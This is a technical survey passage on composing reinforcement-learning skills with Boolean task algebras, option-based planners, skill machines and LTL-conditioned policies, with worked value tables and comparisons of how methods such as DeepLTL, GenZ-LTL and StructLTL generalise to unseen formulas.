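In the corridor, the agent can now learn "blue" and "square" and derive "blue and not square". The table shows the value of each object if the agent starts in the right direction. Starting in the wrong direction lowers the value by 0.2 because the agent takes two extra steps, one out and one back.

| Object | Steps | Blue | Square | All goals | No goals | Not square | Blue and not square |
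|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 2 left | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Beige circle | 3 left | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.7 | −0.4 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| Beige square | 4 right | −0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Blue circle | 6 right | 1.4 | −0.7 | 1.4 | −0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

For example, "not square" gives the beige circle a value of 1.7 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.7. The highest value in the last column is 1.4, for the blue circle, so the agent goes right. The true value of the task is also 1.4.

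The method doesn't detect impossible tasks. The task "blue and not blue" has the values in the "no goals" column, where the highest is −0.3, so the agent would fetch the blue square. A designer who wants the agent to refuse such a task has to check separately whether any goal satisfies it.

### The theorem

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, applying the operations to optimal extended Q-functions gives the optimal extended Q-function of the combined task, however many operations the expression contains. Mathematicians call this correspondence between tasks and their optimal extended Q-functions a homomorphism.

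The proof depends on the fact that the best route to a given goal is the same in every task. Let C(s, g, a) be the sum of the step rewards on that route after action a, and let r_M(g) be the terminal reward of g in task M. Then, for every goal the agent can reach,

Q̄_M(s, g, a) = C(s, g, a) + r_M(g).

C does not depend on the task, so taking the larger or smaller of two Q̄-values is the same as taking the larger or smaller terminal reward and adding C. For "not", C is added twice and subtracted once, which leaves C plus the reflected reward. If the agent can't reach a goal, its values for that goal are the same in all tasks, so the operations leave them unchanged.

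The theorem still holds if terminal rewards can take more than two values, but the operations then don't obey all the laws of Boolean logic. Suppose task M gives a goal a reward of 1, about halfway between the rewards for wanted and unwanted goals. "Not" changes this to 2 − 0.1 − 1 = 0.9, so "M and not M" gives the goal a reward of 0.9 instead of −0.1. *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman) develops the theory for lattices, which are more general than Boolean algebras.

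### The original experiments

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the algebra in Four Rooms, a grid with a goal in the centre of each room. The agent learned two base tasks, going to either top room and going to either left room. By combining them, it could solve all 16 tasks possible with four goals. One of these was "neither top nor left", which sends the agent to the bottom-right room, although neither base task had rewarded it for going there.

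The base tasks come from numbering the goals in binary. Four goals need two digits, and each digit defines a base task, which is to reach any goal where that digit is 1. The number of base tasks grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals. K base tasks can be combined into up to 2^(2^K) tasks, compared with 2^K − 1 if "or" is the only operation. In a version of Four Rooms with 40 goals, the agent needed seven base tasks, whereas an earlier method limited to "or" needed 40. (The paper's formula, ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 for n goals, gives six.) Each extended Q-function took more experience to learn than an ordinary one, but only by a constant factor.

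They also used the video game from the work on soft Q-functions. A deep Q-network received an image of the goal along with the screen image. After training on the tasks "blue" and "square", the agent could collect objects that were blue or square, objects that were both, or objects that were exactly one of the two. It could not have collected only purple circles, because neither base task distinguishes purple from beige.

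In further tests, Nangue Tasse and colleagues relaxed their conditions by adding rewards for being near goals, letting each task end only at its own goals, and making the agent slip in random directions. Most of the combined policies in Four Rooms were still optimal or very close to it. The researchers expected errors from neural networks to generally matter far more than violations of the conditions.

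### Two functions are enough

In every row of the table above, the values for "blue" and "square" each match the value in either the "all goals" or the "no goals" column. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that this is true of every task in the family when there are two terminal rewards. A task's values for a goal g equal those of the all-goals task if g is one of the task's desired goals, and those of the no-goals task otherwise.

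An agent that has learned these two functions can therefore apply the logic to sets of goals, without having to learn "blue" or "square" as tasks. "Or" becomes the union of two sets, "and" their intersection and "not" the complement. For example, the goals of "blue" are the blue square and the blue circle, and the goals of "not square" are the two circles. Only the blue circle is in both sets, so the agent takes its value from Q̄_all and the other three values from Q̄_none, which gives the last column of the table.

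Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof credit a 2022 paper by the original group, *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition*, with first noting that the functions take only these two forms. They say the paper did not formalize the observation or work out how it simplifies composition. The same group's later skill machines, which handle sequences, already train only two functions. The link to sets is older than the 2022 paper, since Nangue Tasse (2020) related tasks to subsets of the goals in his master's thesis, *A Task Algebra For Agents In Reinforcement Learning*.

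Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2022) prove in *World Value Functions* that one extended Q-function is enough, because an agent can start with the function for any task and replace the terminal rewards. In the "blue" column, the beige circle has a value of −0.4. Removing its terminal reward of −0.1 leaves −0.3 for the walk, and adding the new reward of 2 gives 1.7. This works for terminal rewards of any size, so the agent only has to learn each goal's terminal reward in the new task. In Four Rooms, an agent that had learned a single task could use this method to go to the hallways or to the bottom of the grid. The equation in the 2020 proof, which splits each value into a route and a terminal reward, already implies this result.

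Learning two functions instead of a logarithmic number saves less work than it might seem. For 40 goals, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof count six base tasks plus the all-goals and no-goals tasks, so the agent learns two functions instead of eight. Each function still needs a separate set of values for every goal, which is usually the larger burden.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof compared the two methods in grids with 4, 8 and 16 goals, one per room. Both methods reached the optimal policy with enough training, but the goal-set method reached it sooner for the same amount of training per function. They suspect that taking the larger or smaller of two unfinished functions mixes values from both, which makes the errors worse. The goal-set method also combined functions faster, and this advantage grew with the number of goals.

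The results were less one-sided in the video game, Boxman. The original method needed fewer training steps per function, but it had to train four functions instead of two, so it needed more steps in total. The final returns were similar. These experiments support the main practical claim that learning extra base tasks does not produce better final policies.

### When actions have random effects

The equation Q̄ = C + r_M assumes that the agent can choose which goal it ends at. On the slippery floor from the section on soft Q-functions, going forward leads to blue or green with equal probability, so it always satisfies "blue or green". With a terminal reward of 2 and a penalty of −20 for reaching the other goal, however, the extended Q-function gives this action a value of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 20 = −9 for both the blue and green goals. The maximum over the two goals is also −9, so the agent avoids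 the only action that is certain to succeed.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested milder randomness in their grids, where the agent sometimes slipped in a random wrong direction. They retrained all the functions for each slip probability. Both methods stayed close to the optimum when slips were rare. At a slip probability of 0.5, both fell below it, and the original method fell further. With 16 goals, the average gap between the methods was 0.5 for tasks in which 20–40% of the terms were negated and 1.3 for those with 60–80%, where reaching a wanted goal was worth 2. The gap probably grew with negation because "not" adds up the errors of three learned functions, whereas "and" and "or" only choose between existing values. In Boxman, where only one of the five tasks contained a negation, the two methods did equally well.

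These tests don't include the slippery-floor problem. The agent collected a goal by choosing to stay on it, and this action never failed, so a slip could delay the agent but not make it end at the wrong goal. Good results with slips are therefore weak evidence of how the agent would perform in environments where the outcome itself is random.

The counterexample from the previous section, by Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, shows how bad such environments can be. In it, the agent makes a single choice. There is one action for each non-empty set X of goals, which leads to a random goal in X and costs 0.5 / |X|², where |X| is the number of goals in X. Ending at a wanted goal earns 1. With three goals A, B and C, of which the task wants A and B, some of the expected returns are:

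| Action's set X | Chance of a wanted goal | Cost | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| {A, C} | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| {A, B, C} | 2/3 | 0.056 | 0.61 |

The best action is the one whose set matches the task exactly, because a smaller set incurs a larger penalty and a larger set may lead to an unwanted goal. This holds for every task, so n goals have 2ⁿ − 1 different optimal actions, one for each non-empty set. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof conclude that a method that takes the maximum, or another convex combination, over the Q-functions of a small set of policies cannot always be optimal.

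This conclusion is too strong for the example. An agent with successor features, including one for the action's cost, could calculate the return of every action for any task. It would need only one stored policy, because the episode ends after the first action. In a longer task, the value of reaching this choice would depend on which action the agent takes there, and a small set of policies might no longer be enough.

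For random environments, *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* gives a weaker guarantee, a bound on how well a combined policy performs on a new task. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe this as a guarantee of approximate optimality and note that exact optimality no longer holds. The same paper applies composition to an agent that meets tasks one after another. The agent tries to express each new task in terms of those it knows. If it can't, it learns a new skill, starting from the closest combination. In their slides on the paper, Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that for n goals, the agent eventually needs between log n and n skills.

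### How much the algebra composes

The number of tasks grows super-exponentially with the number of base tasks, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues noted, but the total is just the number of subsets of the goals. Forty goals have 2⁴⁰ subsets, or about a trillion tasks. In every task, the agent takes the best route to one of the same 40 goals, so it has learned 40 ways to behave, and the logical expression only determines which of them are acceptable. The agent never has to combine parts of two skills into a new route, as Haarnoja's robot did when it stacked blocks while avoiding an obstacle.

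The method thus relies mostly on the extended Q-function, which had a precursor. In 1993, Leslie Kaelbling proposed learning the distance from every state to every goal. Nangue Tasse and colleagues say their functions differ from hers in using task-dependent rewards. Under their conditions, however, the task affects only one number per goal, and the rest of the value is the reward accumulated on the way to that goal.

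Combining Q-functions has the advantage that, unlike combining goal sets, it doesn't require a list of each skill's goals. An agent that learned "blue" and "square" from rewards alone has no such list, but its two networks reflect which objects earned a reward, so it can still combine the skills by taking the smaller of their values. This advantage mostly disappears for tasks written as formulas, because the labelling function already determines which goals are blue and which are square.

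## Planning over learned skills with a task automaton

The Boolean task algebra lets an agent choose among goals but not put them in order. A task automaton can supply the order. The agent first learns a set of skills that are not tied to a particular task. When the agent receives a new formula, the automaton determines which skills would make progress from its current state, and a planner chooses among them.

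Most planners of this kind treat a skill as an option, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An option consists of a set of states where the agent may start it, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. For example, the option "go to blue" might start anywhere and stop when the robot enters blue. The planner treats it as a single action that takes a variable number of steps. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a robot can reuse a skill for a new goal only if the skill's start conditions and effects still make sense in the new combination.

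### One option for each subgoal

Araki, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Logical Options Framework*, sort propositions by their role in the task:

- *Subgoals* are places the agent has to reach, such as a delivery address. The agent learns one option for each.
- *Safety propositions* are things to avoid, such as obstacles. Each carries a cost.
- *Event propositions* are things the agent can't control, such as the cancellation of an order.

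The formula has to split in a similar way, into what must happen and what must never happen. Only the first part goes into the task automaton. For the running task, the first part is F (blue ∧ F green) and the second is G ¬yellow. This prohibition is stricter, but that makes no difference here because the episode ends at green.

The agent learns its options with the environment's penalties included. In the grid that Araki and colleagues used, each step carries a penalty of 1 and each obstacle square adds another 1,000, so the agent learns options that go around obstacles. For every option o, the agent also needs the expected reward R_o(s) from state s until the option stops, and the probability T_o(s′ | s), discounted by the time taken, that the option stops in s′.

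The planner then uses value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly to a known model. If there are no events and all automaton states have the same weight, the update is

Q(f, s, o) ← R_o(s) + Σ T_o(s′ | s) V(f′, s′), summed over s′,

where f is the automaton state, f′ is the automaton state after the agent reaches s′, and V(f, s) is the highest Q-value of any option. Each option's value thus includes the cost of everything that still has to happen after it.

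The earlier map with two blue squares shows the effect. The framework allows each subgoal to be true in only one state, so a designer would name the nearer square blue₁ and the one close to green blue₂, and write the task as F ((blue₁ ∨ blue₂) ∧ F green). With a cost of 1 per step and no discounting, the planner compares these totals:

| Option | Reward until it stops | Best reward afterwards | Total |
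|---|---|---|---|
| Go to blue₁ | −3 | −12 | −15 |
| Go to blue₂ | −5 | −2 | −7 |

It therefore chooses blue₂, while a greedy planner that always took the cheapest next option would choose blue₁.

### When the options give the best overall route

Araki and colleagues prove that their planner earns as much as the best policy that chooses every single action with the whole task in view. The main conditions are:

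- Each subgoal is true in exactly one state, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- All rewards are negative and finite, and an episode ends only when the agent reaches its goal. Never finishing is then infinitely bad, so an optimal policy always finishes.
- The agent can complete the task from every automaton state by reaching subgoals, without having to wait for an event.
- The agent knows from the start which events will occur.

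The one-state condition makes it harmless to learn each option separately. The agent ends up in the same place however it reaches blue₂, so the shortest way there is always the right one. If a single option for "blue" covered both squares, it would stop at the nearer one, and the whole trip would take 15 steps instead of 7. The same problem caused the longer route on the coffee-and-mail task in Kuric and colleagues' tests.

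The guarantee of satisfaction covers only what must happen, not what is prohibited. If the only way to a subgoal leads through an obstacle, the agent goes through it, because a finite penalty is better than never finishing. A designer can reverse this priority by ending the episode at any violation, but then the agent may leave the task unfinished.

Prohibitions are also harder to change than subgoals. The options are trained with penalties for violating the old prohibitions, so a new prohibition requires retraining them, whereas a new order of subgoals only requires replanning. Prohibitions must also normally stay the same throughout a task, which rules out instructions such as "avoid yellow until blue, then avoid magenta". Araki and colleagues suggest working around this by training separate policies for each state of a second automaton that tracks the prohibitions.

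### A delivery grid and two robot arms

Araki and colleagues tested the framework in a delivery grid, on a simulated two-joint arm that reaches for coloured balls, and on a simulated robot arm that packs food into a lunchbox. Each environment had four tasks: one with a fixed sequence, one with a choice, one that a cancellation could change, and one that combined all three features.

The framework achieved as high a return as a version that used Q-learning instead of value iteration. The greedy planner learned just as quickly but levelled off at a lower return on the tasks with a choice, although the gap was small for the two arms. An agent with options but no automaton could not satisfy the tasks.

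For a new task, value iteration needed 10 to 50 rounds to find a good plan. Araki and colleagues call these "retraining steps", but they require no new experience in the environment, so the method is zero-shot in the sense used here. The version with Q-learning needed about 50 to 250.

Reward machines, which learn a policy for each automaton state, took much longer to train than the options. This is weak evidence about the two designs, because the options earned a reward at every subgoal and the reward machines earned one only at the end of the task. Araki and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not inherently more efficient. On the two-joint arm, the reward machines eventually earned more reward than the options. Each subgoal there was a small sphere instead of a single state, so a policy trained on the whole task could learn to swing through one sphere towards the next.

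The results for the lunchbox arm are the least certain. They come from one trained policy and two test runs per task, and the paper is inconsistent about how well the reward machines performed. The main text says they eventually did better on both arms, but the appendix says they found no solution to the lunchbox tasks in 10 million steps.

### Skills that can be combined before they are put in order

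An agent with one option for each proposition can fetch a blue object and then a square. But it can't fetch a non-square blue object and then a non-blue square, because neither option accounts for the other property. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) solves this by using the Boolean task algebra to build the skill for each step of a sequence.

The algebra requires all skills to have the same possible endings, but a skill for blue normally ends at blue and a skill for green at green. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore add a termination action, which lets the agent stop anywhere. They also add a record of violated constraints. A constraint is a proposition whose truth value may have to stay the same while the skill runs. If the value changes, the change stays on record until the skill ends.

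A goal is the set of propositions that are true when the agent stops, together with any marks. Suppose yellow is the only constraint and yellow* is its mark. A robot that stops in blue has reached the goal {blue} if it avoided yellow on the way, and {blue, yellow*} if it drove through yellow. Both runs end in the same place but reach different goals, so the agent can learn a separate value for each.

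A skill primitive is the extended Q-function for one proposition or mark. The reward is 1 for stopping with that proposition or mark in the goal, and 0 otherwise. The original algebra assumed no discounting, but its operations for "and", "or" and "not" still give the right results with discounting when transitions are deterministic. In that case, each optimal value is either 0 or a power of γ that depends only on the distance to the goal.

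### The skill machine for the running task

To turn the automaton into a reward machine, the agent adds a reward of 1 for entering "done". It then runs value iteration on this machine alone, without any environment states:

Q(u, σ) ← r(u, σ) + γ · max over σ′ of Q(u′, σ′)

Here u is the machine state, σ is the Boolean expression on one of its arrows, r is the reward for taking that arrow and u′ is the state it leads to. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

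| Machine state | Expression | Next state | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | blue | Blue reached | 0.9 |
| Start | yellow | Failed | 0 |
| Start | neither | Start | 0.81 |
| Blue reached | green | Done | 1 |
| Blue reached | yellow | Failed | 0 |
| Blue reached | neither | Blue reached | 0.9 |

In each machine state, the expression with the highest value becomes the target, and expressions with a value of 0 become constraints. This gives one skill for each unfinished state:

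- *Start:* blue ∧ ¬yellow ∧ ¬yellow*
- *Blue reached:* green ∧ ¬yellow ∧ ¬yellow*

The agent composes each skill from its primitives. In the state "start", only the goal {blue} satisfies the expression, so the agent takes the action with the highest value for reaching blue while avoiding yellow. It never has to use the termination action. When the labelling function outputs blue, the machine moves to "blue reached", and the agent clears its record of violations and switches to the skill for green.

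This construction relies on the automaton excluding impossible assignments. A translation program that didn't account for the zones being disjoint would add an arrow from "start" to "done" for entering blue and green at once. That arrow's value would be 1, compared with 0.9 for blue, so the robot would pursue a goal it can't reach. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid such arrows in most of their tasks by writing sequences in the form F (blue ∧ X F green), where green must come at a later step. When they tested a task with such an arrow, their agent tried to reach two places at once and failed completely.

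### What the theorems cover

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that a skill machine built this way completes its task if transitions are deterministic and the agent can satisfy every expression in the machine from every environment state. The composed skills are optimal, so each one reaches its target and moves the machine closer to acceptance. The second condition must also cover the task's constraints. If yellow zones surround the only blue zone, the robot can reach blue only by crossing yellow, which fails the task.

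Each skill is the best one for its own step, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues call recursive optimality, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the whole route is the shortest. On the map with two blue squares, the skill for blue goes to the nearer one. Naming the squares blue₁ and blue₂ helped the Logical Options Framework, but it would not help here because the planner has no information about distances, so both names would have a value of 0.9.

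A second theorem states that every task has a skill machine that agrees with the optimal policy, but only in the sense that the optimal action is among those the machine rates highest. A skill with the target "stop anywhere" would meet this requirement by rating all actions equally, so the theorem guarantees little about the route the agent takes.

If the reachability condition fails, a locally best skill can waste time or even make the task impossible to finish. Suppose an agent has to get coffee and then go to the office. One coffee machine is 4 steps away, in a cell that the agent can never leave, and another is 6 steps away in an ordinary cell. The coffee skill takes the agent to the nearer machine, where it gets stuck. Nangue Tasse and colleagues built this trap into their office grid, and their agent failed when it started closer to the trap. GenZ-LTL has the same weakness, since it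 entered purple zones without regard to the green ones it still needed.

### The office grid, moving objects and Safety Gym

The office grid has 120 states, and its tasks use ten propositions and one constraint, not to break any decorations. The agent trained its 11 primitives once, for 100,000 steps, and then used them for four tasks. The hardest was to deliver mail until none was left, then deliver coffee while people were in the office, then patrol four rooms. The baselines trained directly on the tasks for 400,000 steps.

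Without further learning, the skill machines were close to optimal. Ordinary Q-learning had trouble learning to deliver both coffee and mail, and it never learned the hardest task. Only the baselines that also chain separate skills learned it.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues then fine-tuned the behaviour with Q-learning on the tasks themselves. While exploring, the agent usually takes the action with the highest score, which is the larger of γ times the newly learned value and 1 − γ times the skill machine's value. With γ = 0.9, the learned value determines the score once it exceeds a ninth of the skill machine's value, so the skill machine mainly guides the early stages. The fine-tuned agent started well above the baselines and converged faster. It also learned the optimal policy in the grid with the trap and on the task where the skill machine had failed completely.

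The second experiment used the video game with coloured squares and circles. Objects now reappeared at random positions after the agent collected them, and each task repeated until the episode ended after 50 steps. The agent learned from screen images, so its primitives were only approximately optimal, but its average returns were still very close to the optimum. It sometimes failed on the two tasks with the most difficult conditions, such as collecting blue objects or squares but never blue squares. Nangue Tasse and colleagues attribute these failures to small errors in the primitives, which add up when the agent combines the primitives.

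The continuous-control experiments took place in Safety Gym, a simulator in which a robot moves among buttons, a cylinder and blue regions. The paper shows example paths for six tasks, including one that requires the robot to enter a blue region at one stage and avoid all of them at another. These paths show that the method can work with continuous actions, but the paper gives no success rates to show how reliably. It reports fine-tuning results only for the office grid.

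Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof later repeated the experiments in the office grid and Safety Gym. In the office grid, training 13 separate value functions gave practically the same returns as training two and deriving the rest. As in their other tests, combining sets of goals was faster than combining Q-values.

### Automata and planners for robots that learn from demonstrations

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 apply similar schemes to robots that learn their skills from human demonstrations instead of rewards. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026) train one policy on all the demonstrations instead of using a list of named skills. In each situation, the policy proposes several short sequences of actions. For each sequence, a second network predicts which propositions will be true the next time the assignment changes.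 Neither network receives a formula during training.

The automaton of the new task then ranks the proposals. An automaton state that is d arrows away from acceptance has the value γᵈ, and a state from which acceptance is impossible has the value 0. With γ = 0.9, the running task gives "start" 0.81, "blue reached" 0.9 and "done" 1. Suppose each of three proposals has a 90% chance of leading to one colour and otherwise leaves the automaton unchanged:

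| Predicted colour | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Blue | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.891 |
| Green | 0.81 |
| Yellow | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081 |

The robot carries out the first few actions of the proposal for blue, updates the automaton and gets new proposals from the policy. Like a skill machine, this method counts arrows in the automaton and ignores distances in the environment, so it does not favor a blue zone close to green.

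Zoellner and colleagues argue that a policy conditioned on formulas would need far too many demonstrations, since 10 propositions already allow 100,000 ordered sequences of five events. This overstates the difficulty, because policies such as DeepLTL can carry out many formulas they never saw in training. A stronger argument for their predictor is that many propositions don't show a robot how close it is to making them true. If the robot can observe only whether a light is on, barely missing the switch looks the same as moving away from it. The predictor can learn from demonstrations which movements usually end with the light on.

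The system can also obey a prohibition that was absent from training, such as a region the robot must not enter. It uses a learned model of the robot's motion to adjust the chosen actions so that the robot stays farther from the region. The Logical Options Framework would have to retrain its options to do this. However, the adjustment is only local and depends on the model's accuracy. Zoellner and colleagues report that the system reliably executes unseen formulas in a navigation task, in the simulated manipulation benchmark CALVIN and on a real robot.

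Other systems replace the automaton or change where it comes from. *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (2026) uses a classical planner, which requires a list of each skill's preconditions and effects. The skills predict how the relevant facts will change as they run, and the planner uses these predictions to replan. *BT-TL-DMPs* (2025) translates part of a temporal-logic specification into a behaviour tree, which determines which manipulation skill runs next. *LATMOS* (2025) learns an automaton from sequences of observations, so nobody has to write the specification. It keeps this automaton separate from the robot's policy so that a planner can work out the steps of the task without considering the robot's individual actions.

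## How trained agents fare on formulas unlike their training formulas

A planner over fixed skills can put its subgoals in any order, because no network has to interpret the formula. A specification-conditioned policy has to interpret its task, or the part of it that it receives, so its success on an unseen formula depends on how that formula differs from the ones in training.

### Ways a formula can be new

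| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Length | Twelve targets in a row, after training on two |
| Nesting | "Until you reach magenta, any visit to blue obliges you to visit green and then yellow" |
| Conjunction | Holding a crate and a vase in region A, after training on pairs such as "crate and vase" |
| Proposition | A cyan zone, after training on four other colours |
| Negation | "Avoid blue", after training in which blue was only ever a target |
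| Horizon | Patrolling forever, after training on tasks that end |
| Satisfiability | "Blue and green at once, or magenta", where blue and green never overlap |

A formula unlike the training formulas can still give a network familiar input, depending on how the agent encodes it. LTL2Action receives the formula's parse tree, which changes with deeper nesting. DeepLTL receives only a path through the formula's automaton, and this path can be short and similar to those seen in training even when the formula is deeply nested.

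Systematic generalization is the ability to recombine familiar parts in new ways. León, Shanahan and Belardinelli studied it early, in *Systematic Generalisation through Task Temporal Logic and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), and returned to temporal specifications in *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This* (2021). Jackermeier and colleagues group the methods in both papers with GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL, as methods that split a formula into subtasks and give them to a goal-conditioned policy one at a time.

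The more recent comparisons don't isolate negation. GenZ-LTL, DeepLTL and StructLTL all train with every proposition both as a target and as something to avoid, so a test formula with more prohibitions is harder for them but contains no negation they haven't seen. GenZ-LTL's reduced observation puts the readings for any forbidden colour into the same "avoid" slot, so a new negation would make no difference. StructLTL uses one learned layer to negate any proposition, which should help with a new negation, but confirming this would require an experiment that withholds a negation from training.

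### Five methods on the same formulas

The widest comparison is in *One Subgoal at a Time*, which tested GenZ-LTL against four retrained baselines. Eight of the formulas came from the DeepLTL paper. The other eight were longer and had more prohibitions, for example this one for ZoneEnv:

F (blue ∧ (¬yellow U (green ∧ F (yellow ∧ (¬(magenta ∨ green) U blue)))))

The robot has to go to blue, then to green without touching yellow, then to yellow, and then back to blue without touching magenta or green. Each row of the table gives the average success rate on four formulas, from five training runs with 100 episodes each:

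| Formulas | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | RAD embeddings | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, from the DeepLTL paper | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| LetterWorld, longer | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| ZoneEnv, from the DeepLTL paper | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| ZoneEnv, longer | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

LTL2Action, whose network has to interpret the whole remaining formula, had the lowest success rate in every row. GenZ-LTL's success rate hardly declined on the longer formulas.

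The success rates don't distinguish between agents that made the task impossible and agents that ran out of time. Three of the four longer ZoneEnv formulas contain only requirements that begin with F, like the one above. On these, a wrong turn wastes time but can't make the task impossible, so an agent fails mainly by not finishing within 1,000 steps. Successful runs on the longer formulas took an average of 886 steps for LTL2Action, 647 for RAD embeddings and 409 for GenZ-LTL. A longer time limit would probably have raised the success rates of LTL2Action and RAD embeddings considerably.

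The fourth formula forbids magenta and yellow until the robot reaches blue, so entering either one too early cannot be undone. LTL2Action violated the formula in 49% of episodes, DeepLTL in 12%, RAD embeddings in 2% and GenZ-LTL in 1%. RAD embeddings were slower than DeepLTL on this formula but safer. DeepLTL was safer on two LetterWorld formulas that also allow irreversible mistakes, with violation rates of 3% and 2%, compared with 17% and 13% for RAD embeddings. LTL2Action again had the most violations, at 33% and 47%, and GenZ-LTL had almost none.

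A separate ZoneEnv test doubled the time limit and varied task length. The agents had to reach 4 to 12 targets in order, or one to five targets with two colours to avoid on the way to each. As the sequences without prohibitions grew longer, DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL got worse faster than GenZ-LTL, and GCRL-LTL often moved too slowly to finish. LTL2Action beat both on these sequences, although it had done worst on the mixed formulas. *One Subgoal at a Time* attributes this to the parse tree of a plain sequence, which stays simple however long the sequence is. Unfamiliar structure seems to cause LTL2Action more trouble than length does.

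Success rates normally fall as sequences get longer, even if the policy is equally reliable at every target. An agent that reaches each target with probability 0.97 completes two in a row 94% of the time and twelve in a row 69% of the time. The success rate falls faster for an agent that is slightly less reliable at each target, so a steeper decline alone doesn't show that the policy performs worse on unfamiliar sequences.

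### Twelve steps after training on two

A policy conditioned on whole sequences can still do well on sequences longer than those it was trained on. Jackermeier and colleagues trained StructLTL on sequences of at most two steps and tested it on random formulas of the form F (ψ₁ ∧ F (ψ₂ ∧ …)), nested up to 12 deep. Its success rate fell as the formulas got deeper but stayed high, and it did better than the baselines.

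A likely explanation is that its attention mechanism penalizes later steps. If twelve steps otherwise scored equally, the first two would get about 63% of the total weight in ZoneEnv and more than 99.9% in the warehouse environment. The policy therefore treats a twelve-step task much like a two-step task, unless the network has learned to give a later step a high score.

This experiment isn't a fair test of how GenZ-LTL handles formula length, because GenZ-LTL has a separate handicap in each of the paper's two environments. In ZoneEnv-NM, entering a purple zone removes the green zones, which penalizes any myopic agent. In the warehouse, GenZ-LTL has to run without its reduced observation.

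### Three conditions at once in a warehouse

Jackermeier and colleagues used WarehouseEnv to test new conjunctions because the zones in ZoneEnv never overlap. WarehouseEnv has three fixed regions, with crates and vases at random positions. At each step, the agent chooses a continuous movement and can pick up or drop an object. Training took 200 million steps, ten times as many as in ZoneEnv-NM.

For the test, they trained agents on conjunctions of at most two conditions and then gave them tasks with three. In the simpler tasks, the agent only has to be in a region while holding both objects. In the others, it also has to put both down there without leaving, which requires "in the region, no crate and no vase". That is a second unfamiliar conjunction, with two negations. The table gives the success rates:

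| Task | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL, full observation | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold both in region A | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Hold both in region B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Hold both at the door | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Bring both to region A and put them down | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Bring both to region B and put them down | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Bring both to the door and put them down | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

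In DeepLTL's training, the assignment {crate, vase, region A} occurs only in sets with other assignments, so the agent never has to reach it as the only target. The set for "crate and vase", for example, also includes holding both objects in region B. StructLTL represents the same target by combining vectors for single propositions, which it has trained on in many combinations.

Low success on a new conjunction could also mean that the task is hard for other reasons. The fifth task allows a check, because its formula also appears in the paper's main experiment, where training included conjunctions of up to three propositions. Success rates fell from 58% in the main experiment to 11% in the second for DeepLTL, from 78% to 65% for GenZ-LTL, and from 97% to 89% for StructLTL. Only DeepLTL's drop is clearly larger than the uncertainty between training runs. So the task was difficult for DeepLTL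 even with the fuller training, but most of its failure in the second experiment came from the unfamiliar conjunctions.

The way StructLTL encodes each Boolean formula also matters. Jackermeier and colleagues replaced its encoder, which follows the fixed "or of ands" structure, with a recurrent network that reads the formula as a list of symbols, and then with a general graph network. Both replacements did worse than the original encoder on the ordinary warehouse tasks. The graph network learned quickly at first but later became unstable. So a network that has to learn what the structure means can have trouble interpreting even a short formula.

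### New colours and new coordinates

A network with a separate learned vector for each proposition has no useful vector for a new one. GenZ-LTL's reduced observation avoids the problem in ZoneEnv because it leaves out the colours. *One Subgoal at a Time* added up to six colours and tested tasks with three targets:

| Colours in the environment | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
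| Violation rate | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Average steps | 307 | 315 | 313 | 323 |

The policy does not need to learn anything about cyan here, as long as the robot has a sensor for it. A proposition about the robot's speed or heading would need a different kind of input, and *One Subgoal at a Time* describes zero-shot adaptation to such propositions as an open problem.

Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *PlatoLTL*, consider propositions that contain numbers. A robot arm may have to move its gripper to position (x, y, z), and any three coordinates give a different proposition. One solution is to divide the space into cells and learn a vector for each, but 20 divisions per axis already make 8,000 cells. PlatoLTL instead treats "position" as a predicate, a template that becomes a proposition once its parameters are filled in. For each predicate f, a small network φ_f turns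 the parameters x into the vector that the rest of the policy uses:

φ(f(x)) = φ_f(x)

The network can learn to give nearby positions similar vectors, so what the agent learns about one position can help with its neighbours. The rest of the policy, which is StructLTL in the main experiments, stays the same.

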